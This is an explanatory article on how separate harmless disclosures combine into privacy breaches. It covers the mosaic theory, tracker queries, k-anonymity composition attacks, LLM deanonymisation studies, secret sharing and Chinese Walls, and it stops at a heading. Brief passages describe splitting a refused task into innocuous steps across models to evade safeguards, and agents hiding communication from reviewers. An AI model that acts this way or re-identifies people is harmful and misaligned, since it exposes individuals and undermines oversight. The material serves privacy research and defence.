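# How AI agents and people combine partial data leaks into a larger breach

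## How harmless pieces of information add up to a breach

A data breach is the disclosure of protected information, or entry to a protected system, without permission. Many breaches start with one serious failure, such as the theft of a whole customer database. Others happen when several parties each obtain something that reveals or permits little on its own, and somebody then combines the pieces. Intelligence agencies, statistical offices and database designers have worked on this problem for decades. AI agents have made it more important because they can query many sources quickly, record the answers and share them with one another.

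An *AI agent* is a language model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as search, code or databases. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, describes a loop in which the model works out a step towards its goal, takes that step and uses the result to decide on the next one, until it has finished. A *fragment* is a piece of information that reveals or permits little by itself but contributes to a breach when combined with others. The *holder* of a piece of data is the person, organisation or agent that has it and decides whether to release it. An AI agent can either hold data or request it. For example, a company may use one agent to answer questions about its payroll while an outsider uses another to ask them.

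A *coalition* is a group of attackers who share an aim and pool what they learn. *Collusion* is cooperation between parties whom a security design expects to act separately. For example, two clerks who compare notes are colluding only if some rule relied on them not to. The *mosaic effect* means that many small disclosures together can reveal more than each does separately. *Compositional leakage* is the narrower case in which answers that are harmless individually disclose a sensitive fact when combined.

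### A firm of 1,000 people

A hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees runs an anonymous staff survey. One respondent writes about treatment for alcoholism and mentions the gym across the road. A colleague wants to know who wrote the comment.

The contractor who ran the survey publishes the comments by department, and this one comes from logistics, where 50 people work. The personnel office's AI agent, which answers questions about the survey, reports that the comment's writer joined the firm in 2019. According to the staff directory, five of the 50 joined that year. The gym posts its membership list for a tournament, and one of the five names is on it.

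The three fragments cut the number of candidates from 1,000 to 50, then to 5, then to 1. They divide it by 20, 10 and 5, and 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and the fragments supply roughly 4.3, 3.3 and 2.3, so none supplies even half of what the colleague needs.

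If start years and gym membership are spread evenly through the firm, the department alone leaves 50 candidates, the start year alone leaves 100, and the gym list alone leaves 200. All three holders could follow a cautious rule never to release anything that narrows the field to fewer than 20 people, and the colleague would still get the name. A holder that checks only its own answer finds nothing wrong, because the danger comes from combining that answer with two others the holder never sees.

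The harm can also begin before the colleague has the last piece. With five candidates left, the colleague has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly, which may be enough for gossip or blackmail. And if the gym's list is out of date, the same reasoning leads the colleague to the wrong person, with equal confidence.

### Aggregation and inference

Two older terms from database security, *aggregation* and *inference*, describe what happened. *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, written by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center in the 1990s, is the standard account of both. Aggregation is a problem when a collection of information needs more protection than any item in it. Inference is a problem when users deduce protected information from information they are allowed to see.

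In their stock example of aggregation, an employee's name and a salary figure may each be open information, while the link between them is sensitive. They call this data association and distinguish it from cardinal aggregation, where the risk comes from collecting many records of the same kind. One office telephone number reveals little, for example, but a complete directory can show how large a secret department is. Designers can control data association through a database's layout and labels. Effective ways to enforce limits on cardinal aggregation were still a matter for research when the work was written.

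Denning and Schlorer give an example of inference that needs only subtraction. An electrical engineering department has one female professor. If somebody publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total salary of the men, anyone can subtract the second total from the first to get her salary, which nobody published.

The colleague in the invented firm likewise inferred a name that none of the data holders had disclosed. If someone had put the directory, the survey and the gym list in one file, that file would have been an aggregate, more dangerous than any of its parts even before anyone inferred the name.

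Ashby and colleagues stress that neither problem involves breaking through a security mechanism. The passwords and access rules work as intended, and the leak comes from the meaning of the data, so the usual repairs don't help. They also criticise the "closed-world assumption", a simplification common in research at the time, which holds that attackers reason only from what is in the database. Real attackers can also learn from a missing record or a changed value, and they use common knowledge and facts from elsewhere, such as the gym's list, which is not in any database the firm controls.

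Usage has since shifted. Lahjouji and Colaco define inference as deducing something from a single response, and compositional leakage as a disclosure that emerges only from two or more responses. By these definitions, the professor's salary and the survey writer's name are both compositional leakage, although the older literature would call them inference.

### What gets pooled

The most familiar kind of breach combines facts about a person or an organisation. The harm lies in what someone learns from them, which can't be undone. For example, once a colleague has used a gym's published list to work out someone's name, removing the list doesn't help.

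Credentials and technical findings work differently from facts because they add up to access. A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. One that opens only a minor account may be of little use until someone else learns that the account contains a second key, or that a particular server runs outdated software. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of agents that probe a target together and combine partial findings into a complete exploit, a working method of attack. If defenders notice in time, they can make the combination useless by cancelling a credential or repairing a server, an advantage they lack with facts.

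Attackers can also combine answers to parts of a larger request. Someone who expects an AI model to refuse a harmful task may split it into steps that look like ordinary work, give the steps to different models or in separate conversations, and join the results. This doesn't require an existing secret, since the answers may contain only general knowledge and routine code that together complete the task.

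### Who does the pooling

In the survey case, one party asks many holders for information, and no holder sees the requests sent to the others. One remedy is a shared log of who asked whom for what, but that log would itself be a sensitive collection of data.

Many askers may instead approach one holder. One person requests the salary total for all the professors, another requests the total for the men, and they combine the answers afterwards. The holder has a record of every request, but under different names. The natural countermeasure is to keep a history of each user's queries and watch for possible inferences. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo briefly dismiss this as resource-intensive and useless against colluding users. Any *stateful defence*, one that judges a request in light of earlier requests and answers, depends on the holder being able to tell which requests belong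 together.

Someone can gather information from an AI agent by watching it work. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent leaves a trail before it gives its answer: the queries it writes, the records it retrieves, what it passes to tools, its notes to memory and its messages to other agents. Anyone who can read a log of those queries learns which records the agent was looking for, even if they never see the answer. The observer makes no suspicious request that someone could refuse, and filtering the final answer does not stop the leak.

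In the last arrangement, a group starts pooling information without a plan. People do this in conversation, and the Waterloo notes give "people talking to each other" as a reason why aggregation outside a database is hard to control. AI agents that share a workspace can do it while carrying out a legitimate job. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe that a poorly specified goal can produce the same effects as an attack, for instance when a coordinating agent directs others to take disruptive actions for a nominally proper end. They want analysts to record whether the intent came from a human instruction, the agents' training or both. The damage may look identical in all three cases, but the remedy differs, because restricting a user's access does little about behaviour that a model acquired in training.

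### Why a coalition counts as one attacker

Security models usually simplify this by treating a coalition as a single attacker who knows everything its members know. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this the normal worst-case assumption when attackers control several machines on a network, and suggest that it may also apply to AI agents.

One person with all the group's notes could work out anything its members can work out by exchanging messages. A system that withstands that person therefore withstands the group, however its members divide the work, so the designer does not have to guess who talks to whom. Cryptographers state this argument formally. If three people in the invented firm hold one fragment each, their fragments separately leave 50, 100 and 200 candidates. The model treats them from the outset as one attacker who has the name, even if they have never met.

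This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Real conspirators lose messages, distrust each other and fail to see which of their fragments matter. The assumption also needs a limit on the coalition's size, because if every party joins, there is no one left to keep information from. Threshold schemes state this limit as a number. That number may be harder to set for AI agents, since members can compromise other agents or induce them to join. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore describe the attacker as an expanding coalition.

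### The mosaic theory in US secrecy law

American courts met the same reasoning in disputes over government secrets, which is where the word "mosaic" comes from. In the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies over the alleged interception of their international messages. The government refused to confirm or deny the interception. The plaintiffs thought a simple yes or no could harm nobody.

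Judge Robb called the argument naive. A foreign government that had corresponded with several plaintiffs could work out which circuits the NSA monitored by comparing the plaintiffs whose messages the agency had acquired with those whose messages it had not. He wrote that modern intelligence work is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair. The court upheld the refusal and held that judges owe the executive "utmost deference" on such claims.

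The U.S. Supreme Court considered this idea in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters had used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, to ask who had carried out MKULTRA, the CIA's research programme on controlling human behaviour. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers had taken part. The CIA named the 59 institutions that agreed to be named and withheld the names of the other 21 and all the researchers. The Court accepted that a knowledgeable observer who learned an institution's name could often deduce the researcher's, so the agency could withhold both. It added that even explaining why something must stay secret might help a foreign intelligence service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Decides Sims* (1985) reported a unanimous victory, although Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed only with the result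 and rejected the majority's broad definition of an intelligence source.

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, made the main objection to this reasoning in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. He argued that the reasoning is "limitless" and that an agency could extend it to "pretty much anything", because any fact might become dangerous when combined with another. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, since the government only has to suppose that an unknown adversary could use the information in an unknown way. This gives agencies with a weak case for secrecy a reason to use it. The worst example he gave was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings after the attacks of 11 September 2001 without looking at what each hearing might reveal. He knew of one Freedom of Information case in which the government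 had made this argument and lost, which concerned summary statistics on the FBI's use of delayed-notice search warrants. Pozen wanted courts to keep deferring to expertise but to reject claims that described no realistic threat.

His objection does not refute the mosaic effect itself. Jaffer (2010) notes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that its users usually offer it as an argument. The difficulty is practical, and private holders of information face it too. Shoe size, lunch hour and commuting route would each have narrowed the field in the invented firm, so a holder who withholds every possible fragment must refuse nearly every question. One US regulation on classified information, *§ 1203.302*, applies a tighter test, which at least requires somebody to have a particular association in mind. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified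 items if it reveals an additional association that meets the standard for secrecy and that the items do not reveal individually.

Lawyers later used the theory against the government. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes how the D.C. Circuit found in *United States v. Maynard* that nearly a month of satellite tracking of a car gave the police a full picture of the driver's life that no single journey would have given. The article makes the same argument against the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. It also reports that the legal scholar Orin Kerr asked how a court should decide when separate pieces of information have become a mosaic, a question that applies well beyond surveillance law.

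### Where research on multi-agent security places the threat

Most surveys of AI agent security organise threats around the parts of a single agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues organise them around interactions between agents, because they consider security in such systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe can form an unsafe whole. Several of their ten categories involve pooling fragments of information. Privacy threats include distributed inference attacks. Swarm attacks include agents that collect partial intelligence in parallel and combine it, as well as the floods of traffic that knock websites offline. A "heterogeneous attack" splits a task among models with different skills and safeguards. Agents may also hide their communication from the people and programs that review it. The taxonomy was meant to anticipate threats that few people had yet observed,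 so it describes what the structure of these systems makes possible without measuring how often it happens.

Lahjouji and Colaco classify leaks by the data involved and separate what leaks from what triggers the leak. Compositional leakage is one of their six outcomes. The triggers include malicious instructions planted in a document that an agent reads, permissions wider than the task requires, and another agent that has been compromised and gathers over many messages what no single message reveals. They consider compositional leakage the outcome most specific to AI agents and the one that step-by-step checks address least.

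Among the defences compared, only information-flow control covers both compositional leakage and inference across sessions. It labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached when an agent combines that piece with others, and blocks the result from going anywhere the label doesn't allow. This directly addresses the problem when an agent works inside one company's systems. It helps much less in a case like the anonymous survey, where the contractor, the personnel office and the gym share no labels and the colleague combines the data alone.

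## Joining separate records to identify a person

Record linkage means matching entries about the same person across separate datasets. If only one dataset has names, a match can put a name on a record that its holder released as anonymous. Researchers call this re-identification or deanonymisation. The colleague in the invented firm needed three sources to re-identify someone, while the best-known real case needed two.

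### Governor Weld's hospital record

In the 1990s, the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts gave researchers hospital data on state employees after deleting names and other direct identifiers. Governor William Weld assured the public that this protected patients' privacy. Latanya Sweeney, then an MIT graduate student in computer science, looked for Weld's own record. Barth-Jones (2012) retells the story to criticise it in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*.

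Weld lived in Cambridge, and Sweeney bought the city's list of registered voters for $20. It gave each voter's name and address, along with three details that were also in the hospital data: ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three who lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent the governor's record, including his diagnoses and prescriptions, to his office.

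Joining records can identify a person because each added field multiplies the number of possible combinations. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) counts two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years, which makes 365,000 possible combinations for only 54,805 Cambridge voters. Many of the combinations that occur therefore belong to only one voter. She calls a set of fields like this a quasi-identifier. Using the 1990 census, she estimated that ZIP code, sex and birth date were likely to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. The figure fell to 53% when she used town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% when she used county.

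Golle repeated the exercise with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. Both figures are estimates from the number of people of each age in each area, since the census tables do not list birthdays. In *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy*, Barth-Jones (2016) listed them with a third figure, 28%, from Sweeney's 2013 work, and put question marks after both of Sweeney's figures.

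### Was the governor an unusually easy target?

Weld collapsed on stage at a college graduation in May 1996. Television stations showed the video repeatedly, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Barth-Jones argues that anyone who followed the news knew Weld had to be in the data and could recognise his record from the dates and the diagnosis, without a voter list. An attacker who picked a random Cambridge resident would not know whether that person worked for the state or had been in hospital.

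The voter list was also incomplete. It covered 55% of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents, so an unlisted man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. Barth-Jones calls the assumption that nobody is missing "the myth of the perfect population register". The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 had his birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62%. With 150 men, the chance is 66%. By this estimate, the voter list alone had about a one-in-three chance of pointing to the wrong man.

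That calculation overstates the doubt, because the list had already ruled out every registered voter except Weld. Only unregistered men could cause a false match, and Barth-Jones puts the unregistered share of Cambridge adults at about 35%. If the same share applies to men of 50, around 61 of them were unregistered, and the chance that the match is right rises to about 85%. His objection still holds, though the doubt is smaller. A match against an incomplete list can be wrong, and people who retell the story usually leave out how likely that is.

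The case influenced American law. Since 2003, privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) have included a standard for removing identifying details from health data. It allows the year of birth but not the full date, and at most the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that the details allowed under this standard would have matched 7,299 people besides Weld. In a government test in 2011, a team of statisticians used an expensive commercial data source to try to identify about 15,000 patients whose records met the standard. The hospital system confirmed two of the matches.

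Sweeney says in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that any unique combination of details, demographic or not, can identify a person if it appears in both a named and an unnamed dataset. She also tested her method on people who were not famous. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team named 241 of them, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* gives the accuracy as 84–97%.

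The results of the genome test and the hospital test are compatible because the volunteers had supplied exact birth dates, while the hospital records gave only birth years. The 42% is also lower than either census estimate. A person who is unique in the population is exposed only if the attacker has a named list that includes them.

### Getting one salary out of two totals

Even if a data holder releases no individual records and answers only questions about groups, someone can learn about one person by subtracting one answer from another, as happened with the female professor. Requiring a minimum group size does not prevent this.

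Suppose a firm's payroll database gives salary totals only for groups of at least five people. Ana asks for the total for all 20 people in the sales office and gets $1,240,000. Ben asks for the total for the 19 people other than the office manager and gets $1,150,000. Both groups are far above the minimum size, but subtracting Ben's total from Ana's gives the manager's salary, $90,000.

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed how general the trick is. A tracker is a group that an attacker adds to a forbidden question to bring it up to a permitted size, then subtracts from the answer. In the paper's example, a college with 12 employees has a database that answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10. Without the upper limit, anyone could find one person's salary by subtracting the total for the other 11 from the total for all 12. Dodd is the only female computer science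 professor, so the database blocks a query for her salary. But it returns the total for the seven men, $104,000, and the total for the seven men plus Dodd, $119,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

The same tracker works on anybody in the college. The attacker adds the men's total salary to the women's to get the whole payroll, then asks for the total salary of two groups: all the men together with the target, and all the women together with the target. The sum of those two totals counts the target twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the payroll leaves the target's salary. The attacker only needs to know enough about the target to pick them out.

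Raising the minimum group size helps little. A group can serve as a general tracker if it has at least twice the minimum number of people and leaves at least twice the minimum outside it. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases contain such groups. They cite Schlörer's calculation that often more than 99% of possible groups qualify if the values in each category are equally common, so an attacker can find one by guessing. A minimum high enough to rule out trackers also makes the database nearly useless for statistics, and some attacks on individuals still succeed. They concluded that a database cannot both give exact totals for any group and keep information about individuals completely secret.

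### Why a limit on each user fails

If Ana had asked both questions herself, a database that kept a record of her first question could have refused the second. Denning and Schlorer review several defences of this kind. One refuses questions about any group that overlaps heavily with an earlier group. This stops trackers, but it also stops ordinary research, because someone who has the total for all staff can no longer ask for the men's total. A more precise method, Chin and Ozsoyoglu's "audit expert", keeps a table of everything that follows from the answers so far and detects when a new answer would reveal one person's value.

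However, a database that keeps a separate table for each user misses Ana and Ben, because each of their tables contains one harmless total. A cap on the number of questions per user fails in the same way, because four people can carry out a four-question attack by asking one question each.

One table for all users would catch Ana and Ben because it treats all users as one coalition. But it would also restrict honest people. After Ana's question, the database must refuse Ben's, even if the two have never met and Ben needs the figure for a budget, so what each person may learn depends on who asked first. The audit expert is also practical only for small databases, because its work grows with the square of the number of people in the database, and it misses attacks that produce a close estimate instead of an exact value.

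Adding random noise to its answers lets a database answer more questions. But if it draws new noise each time, users can repeat a question and average the noise away, and a group can divide the repetitions among its members. Denning and Schlorer recommended combining light noise with simple size limits and a log of past questions. They thought this combination gave many applications acceptable security at low cost.

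### k-anonymity and the two hospitals

A shared history of questions covers only one database, but the same people usually appear in several. That overlap turned out to be the weak point of *k-anonymity*, Sweeney's proposal for publishing individual records safely. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 others. The data holder achieves this by making details coarser, for example by changing ZIP code 13012 to 130\*\* and age 28 to "under 30". If the Massachusetts data had been 5-anonymous, Weld's details would have matched at least five hospital records.

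The rule hides which row belongs to a person, but this does not always protect their sensitive information. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) includes an invented hospital table with a group of four patients in their thirties, all of whom have cancer. Someone who knows that their 35-year-old neighbour is in the table learns the diagnosis without working out which row is the neighbour's.

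The paper's main example involves two hospitals in the same city that anonymise their records independently. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has visited both. The first hospital's table is 4-anonymous, and the four records that could be hers list AIDS, heart disease and two viral infections. The second hospital's table is 6-anonymous, and the six records that could be hers list AIDS, flu, two cases of tuberculosis and two of cancer. Only AIDS appears in both lists, so the employer learns that Alice has AIDS.

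Ganta and colleagues call this a composition attack and tested it on two sets of census records, with occupation as the secret. From each set they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common and anonymised each sample separately with k = 5. Intersecting the anonymised samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. It narrowed the answer to four occupations or fewer for over 60% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 95% in the second. The tests assume that the attacker knows who is in both samples and can find each person's group, which is reasonable for an employer but less so for a stranger.

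Larger groups and two stricter versions of k-anonymity, which require a mixture of sensitive values within each group, reduced the damage but did not stop the attack, because two varied lists of sensitive values can still have only one value in common. In the larger dataset, the stricter rules also raised the average group size from 45 people to about 450 under one rule and about 1,300 under the other, leaving researchers with much coarser data. Three or four releases exposed more people than two did when k was small, but made little difference when k was large.

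Each hospital follows its own rule correctly, as do the three holders in the invented firm. Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in k-anonymity, which its designers intended for a single release. Their alternative is differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's data can change the results, whatever else the attacker knows.

### Language models and anonymous accounts

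All these attacks need structured data, or a person patient enough to extract it from unstructured material. This kept most people who write online under a pseudonym fairly safe, because forum posts don't list details such as ZIP code in separate fields. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models remove this protection.

The researchers first tested an AI agent with web search. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and personal web addresses, and the agent then tried to identify the user. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess on the rest. Its recall (the share of all targets it named correctly) was 67%, and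 its precision (the share of its guesses that were right) was 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

The agent did less well in smaller tests on Reddit. It correctly identified 13 of 25 people who posted about academic life and 9 of 36 who posted about software careers. Of the names it gave, 72% were correct in the first group and 90% in the second. Once the direct identifiers were removed, many of the career posts contained only generic remarks about the job.

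One test involved people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 who had discussed their past research. Lermen and colleagues checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, but could not confirm them. Tianshi Li had earlier named 6 of 24 scientists from the same collection by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless to the model, which Lermen and colleagues did not need to do.

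The larger tests used a fixed sequence of four steps instead of the agent. First, a model summarizes the personal details in each account's posts. A search then compares these summaries by meaning and shortlists similar accounts. Next, a reasoning model picks the best candidate or rejects them all. Finally, a confidence score determines whether the system names anyone. An attacker can raise the required score to make each identification more likely to be correct, but the system then names fewer people.

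In the main test, the system looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The baseline was an older method, adapted from the attack Narayanan and Shmatikov used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It compares attributes such as employers, schools and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
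|---|---|---|
| Older attribute matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by meaning only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then a reasoning model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at high precision comes from the reasoning step, which can detect when two profiles share several unusual details or when one detail rules out a match. A larger pool of accounts offers limited protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% among 1,000 accounts to 55% among 89,000, and extrapolating the trend gives about 45% among a million.

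The older method was built for film ratings, so a test on film discussions is a fairer comparison. In this test, the system had to match 9,781 Reddit users' comments in a general film forum to their comments in specialist ones, using only their opinions of films. At 99% precision, its recall was only 2.8%, compared with zero for the older method. Users were much easier to match if they had mentioned more films in both places. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

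### How far the results reach

The subjects of the LinkedIn test had chosen to link their accounts, and people who do that probably reveal more in their posts than people who are hiding. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. They expect the precision to carry over better to people who are hiding, since a system that abstains when the evidence is weak should abstain more often on a careful writer.

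This expectation is open to Barth-Jones's objection about the voter list, that the target may not be on it. In the main tests, every target had a true match among the candidates by design. In reality, the person behind an account may have no LinkedIn page, and then any name the system gives is wrong. Lermen and colleagues examined this with 5,000 Reddit accounts that had no match, and calculated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still have 9% recall at 90% precision. That precision would require no more than about one false match per million unmatched accounts. A sample of 5,000 is far too small to measure such a rate, so the 9% figure deserves little weight.

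The models may also have seen some of the posts during training. Lermen and colleagues think memory cannot fully explain the results, because letting the model reason for longer improved them. They also cite contrary evidence from a 2024 study of real documents by Nyffenegger and colleagues, in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia pages. Today's models are much stronger, but it is also harder to identify someone from a carefully edited judgment than from years of casual posts.

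### When software does the joining

Models lower the price of identifying people, though Lermen and colleagues don't argue that they spot clues a skilled investigator would miss. At $1 to $4 a profile, 338 attempts produced 226 correct names, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. Sweeney's voter list was also cheap, but it worked only on data with matching columns, and someone had to decide that Weld was worth the effort.

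An attacker with software can try to identify everyone instead of choosing a target, then keep only the high-confidence matches. Even a recall of 2.8% among 9,781 film fans means about 270 people identified and around three misidentified. Software also makes checking easier. Barth-Jones doubted that a lone intruder could track down every man aged about 50 among the 35,000 residents of Weld's ZIP code, whereas a model can compare a target with a hundred candidates in one pass. But it still can't rule out someone who appears in no source.

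To make a table k-anonymous, data holders have to list the quasi-identifiers, the details that could identify someone in combination, and make them less specific. They can't rely on this defence for ten years of forum posts, because any remark about a commute or a favourite film could be a quasi-identifier. Models can rewrite text to remove such clues, but studies that Lermen and colleagues cite found that the rewritten text usually keeps enough meaning to identify people.

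Websites can limit how fast anyone downloads posts and refuse bulk exports, which makes it harder to search a whole forum but does little against an agent that looks up one person at a time. AI companies can train their models to refuse or watch for misuse, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about both because customers ask models every day to summarise profiles, search for similar ones and rank the results. Users can protect themselves by writing less or changing accounts often, but in another test the system compared Reddit users' older comments with those they wrote at least a year later and still linked a third of the users at 99% precision.

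## Secret sharing, conflict-of-interest walls and privacy budgets

The two hospitals and the three holders in the invented firm did not plan for someone combining their data. Designers who expect collusion can use several defenses. Cryptographers split a secret so that a small group of people holding pieces learns nothing about it. Financial firms stop one adviser from reading the files of two competitors. Statisticians add noise to their answers and cap the total disclosure. Each approach depends on an assumption about who will collude and stops working when that assumption is wrong.

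### Splitting a secret into shares

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they need one lock for every group of five, because each group must lack the key to one lock. That makes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, which Shamir avoids by using arithmetic instead of locks.

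In a *t-of-n threshold scheme*, a dealer divides a secret into n shares so that any t of them are enough to recover it. Someone with only t − 1 shares learns nothing about it, because every possible secret is still equally likely.

When t is 2, the scheme uses a straight line, since two points determine a line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and everyone knows only that it is a whole number from 0 to 10. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and writes f(x) = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that the dealer divides each result by 11 and keeps the remainder. Three people receive one point each:

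- f(1) = 10, so the first share is (1, 10).
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2, so the second share is (2, 2).
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5, so the third share is (3, 5).

The secret is f(0), a point that the dealer gives to nobody.

The person with (1, 10) knows that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. If the secret is 0, the slope is 10; if the secret is 1, the slope is 9; and so on, up to a secret of 10 and a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share reveals nothing about the secret.

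A second share reveals the secret. From (1, 10) to (2, 2) the line changes by −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs of shares also give 7.

Taking remainders prevents a single share from leaking partial information about the secret. In ordinary arithmetic, the second share would be 13, the secret plus twice the slope. Twice a whole number is even, so the holder of that share would know that the secret is odd. For higher thresholds, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line, with t − 1 random coefficients in place of the single slope.

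Each fragment in the staff survey narrowed the possibilities a little, but a coalition with fewer than t shares learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power it has. With t valid shares, it can recover the entire secret, whether its members are conspiring or holding an authorised meeting.

The protection therefore depends on choosing t well. Shamir's example is a company that requires three executives to sign each cheque, so that a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge one. A higher threshold would require more accomplices, but it would also make it easier to lose the secret by accident and for a minority to block a decision. He suggests n = 2t − 1 as a robust choice for storing keys. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the owner can lose two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing about it.

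The threshold is a number of shares, not people, so Shamir can give higher-ranking people more shares. If the president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, the president can sign alone. But anyone who breaks into the president's computer can then sign alone too.

A thief might steal one share this year and another next year. The dealer can defend against this by drawing a new line through the same secret. With f(x) = 7 + 5x, the new shares are (1, 1), (2, 6) and (3, 0). Someone who combines the old (1, 10) with the new (2, 6) gets the line 3 + 7x and the wrong secret, 3. The defense works only if the holders destroy their old shares and the thief never gets two shares from the same line.

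A shared secret is also vulnerable while people are using it. Shamir's cheque-signing machine reads the shares on three cards, builds a temporary copy of the signature key and then destroys it. The machine holds nothing secret between uses, but an attacker who controlled it during a signing could take the key without having any shares.

Secret sharing suits keys and passwords, which an owner can split before anyone else has them. It could not have protected the survey writer, because the gym and the personnel office need to read their records.

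### Keeping competitors' files apart

A consultant has to read a client's confidential files to give useful advice, so the firm can't hand over shares that are meaningless on their own. But it can control which combinations of files each consultant reads. In Britain, legally binding Stock Exchange rules required such barriers between clients, known as Chinese Walls. Brewer and Nash turned the practice into a formal model in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989).

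The model groups all files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a *conflict-of-interest class*. Bank A and Bank B belong to one class, for example, and an oil company belongs to another. A person may open a file in either of two cases:

- The person has already opened a file about the same company.
- The person has opened nothing in that company's conflict-of-interest class.

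John, a new consultant, may open any file. Once he reads one about Bank A, he may read more about Bank A and about the oil company, but the system blocks everything about Bank B. If he had started with Bank B, it would block Bank A instead. Two consultants of the same rank can therefore have opposite rights. The model is an early stateful defence because the system has to record what each consultant has read.

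Military systems of the time compared a person's clearance with a file's classification, regardless of what the person had read before. Brewer and Nash show why this isn't enough with the example of a consultant who falls ill. Before giving that consultant's client to a colleague, a manager must know whether the colleague has ever read a competitor's files, which a clearance doesn't record.

Under this rule, a firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts. Even that many may be too few, because if all five have also chosen to read about the same oil company, none of them may read about its rival.

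Information can also cross the wall indirectly. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) describes John's colleague Jane, who has read about Bank B and the same oil company. If a malicious program running under John's account copies Bank A's secrets into the oil company's files, Jane can read them there. Brewer and Nash prevent this by forbidding anyone to write to one company's files while able to read another company's undisguised information.

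Sandhu objects that this limit would stop a consultant with two clients from writing anything. He would apply it to each running program instead of each person. A consultant could then work for both a bank and an oil company, but no single program could handle both sets of files.

Under either version, John and Jane can each obey the access rule and still combine the secrets of two competing banks by talking over lunch. Sandhu concedes that no computer control can prevent this, since a determined consultant could just as well telephone a newspaper. He calls it futile to try to stop malicious consultants with software and argues that a firm has to trust its consultants, much as a government trusts people with security clearances.

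The law still gives the wall some force against people who might talk. Brewer and Nash point out that a breach may be criminal fraud, and that in some countries a firm can defend itself against charges of insider dealing by showing that it enforced the policy. A consultant who passes on a secret has to trust the listener not to report the breach.

Both models depend on treating each person as a single user. Brewer and Nash insist that a "user" is a human being. If the system treated every combination of person and program as a separate user, John could open Bank A's files with one program and Bank B's with another. Sandhu likewise assumes that each person has exactly one identity, and leaves it to administrators to ensure this.

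### Putting a number on disclosure

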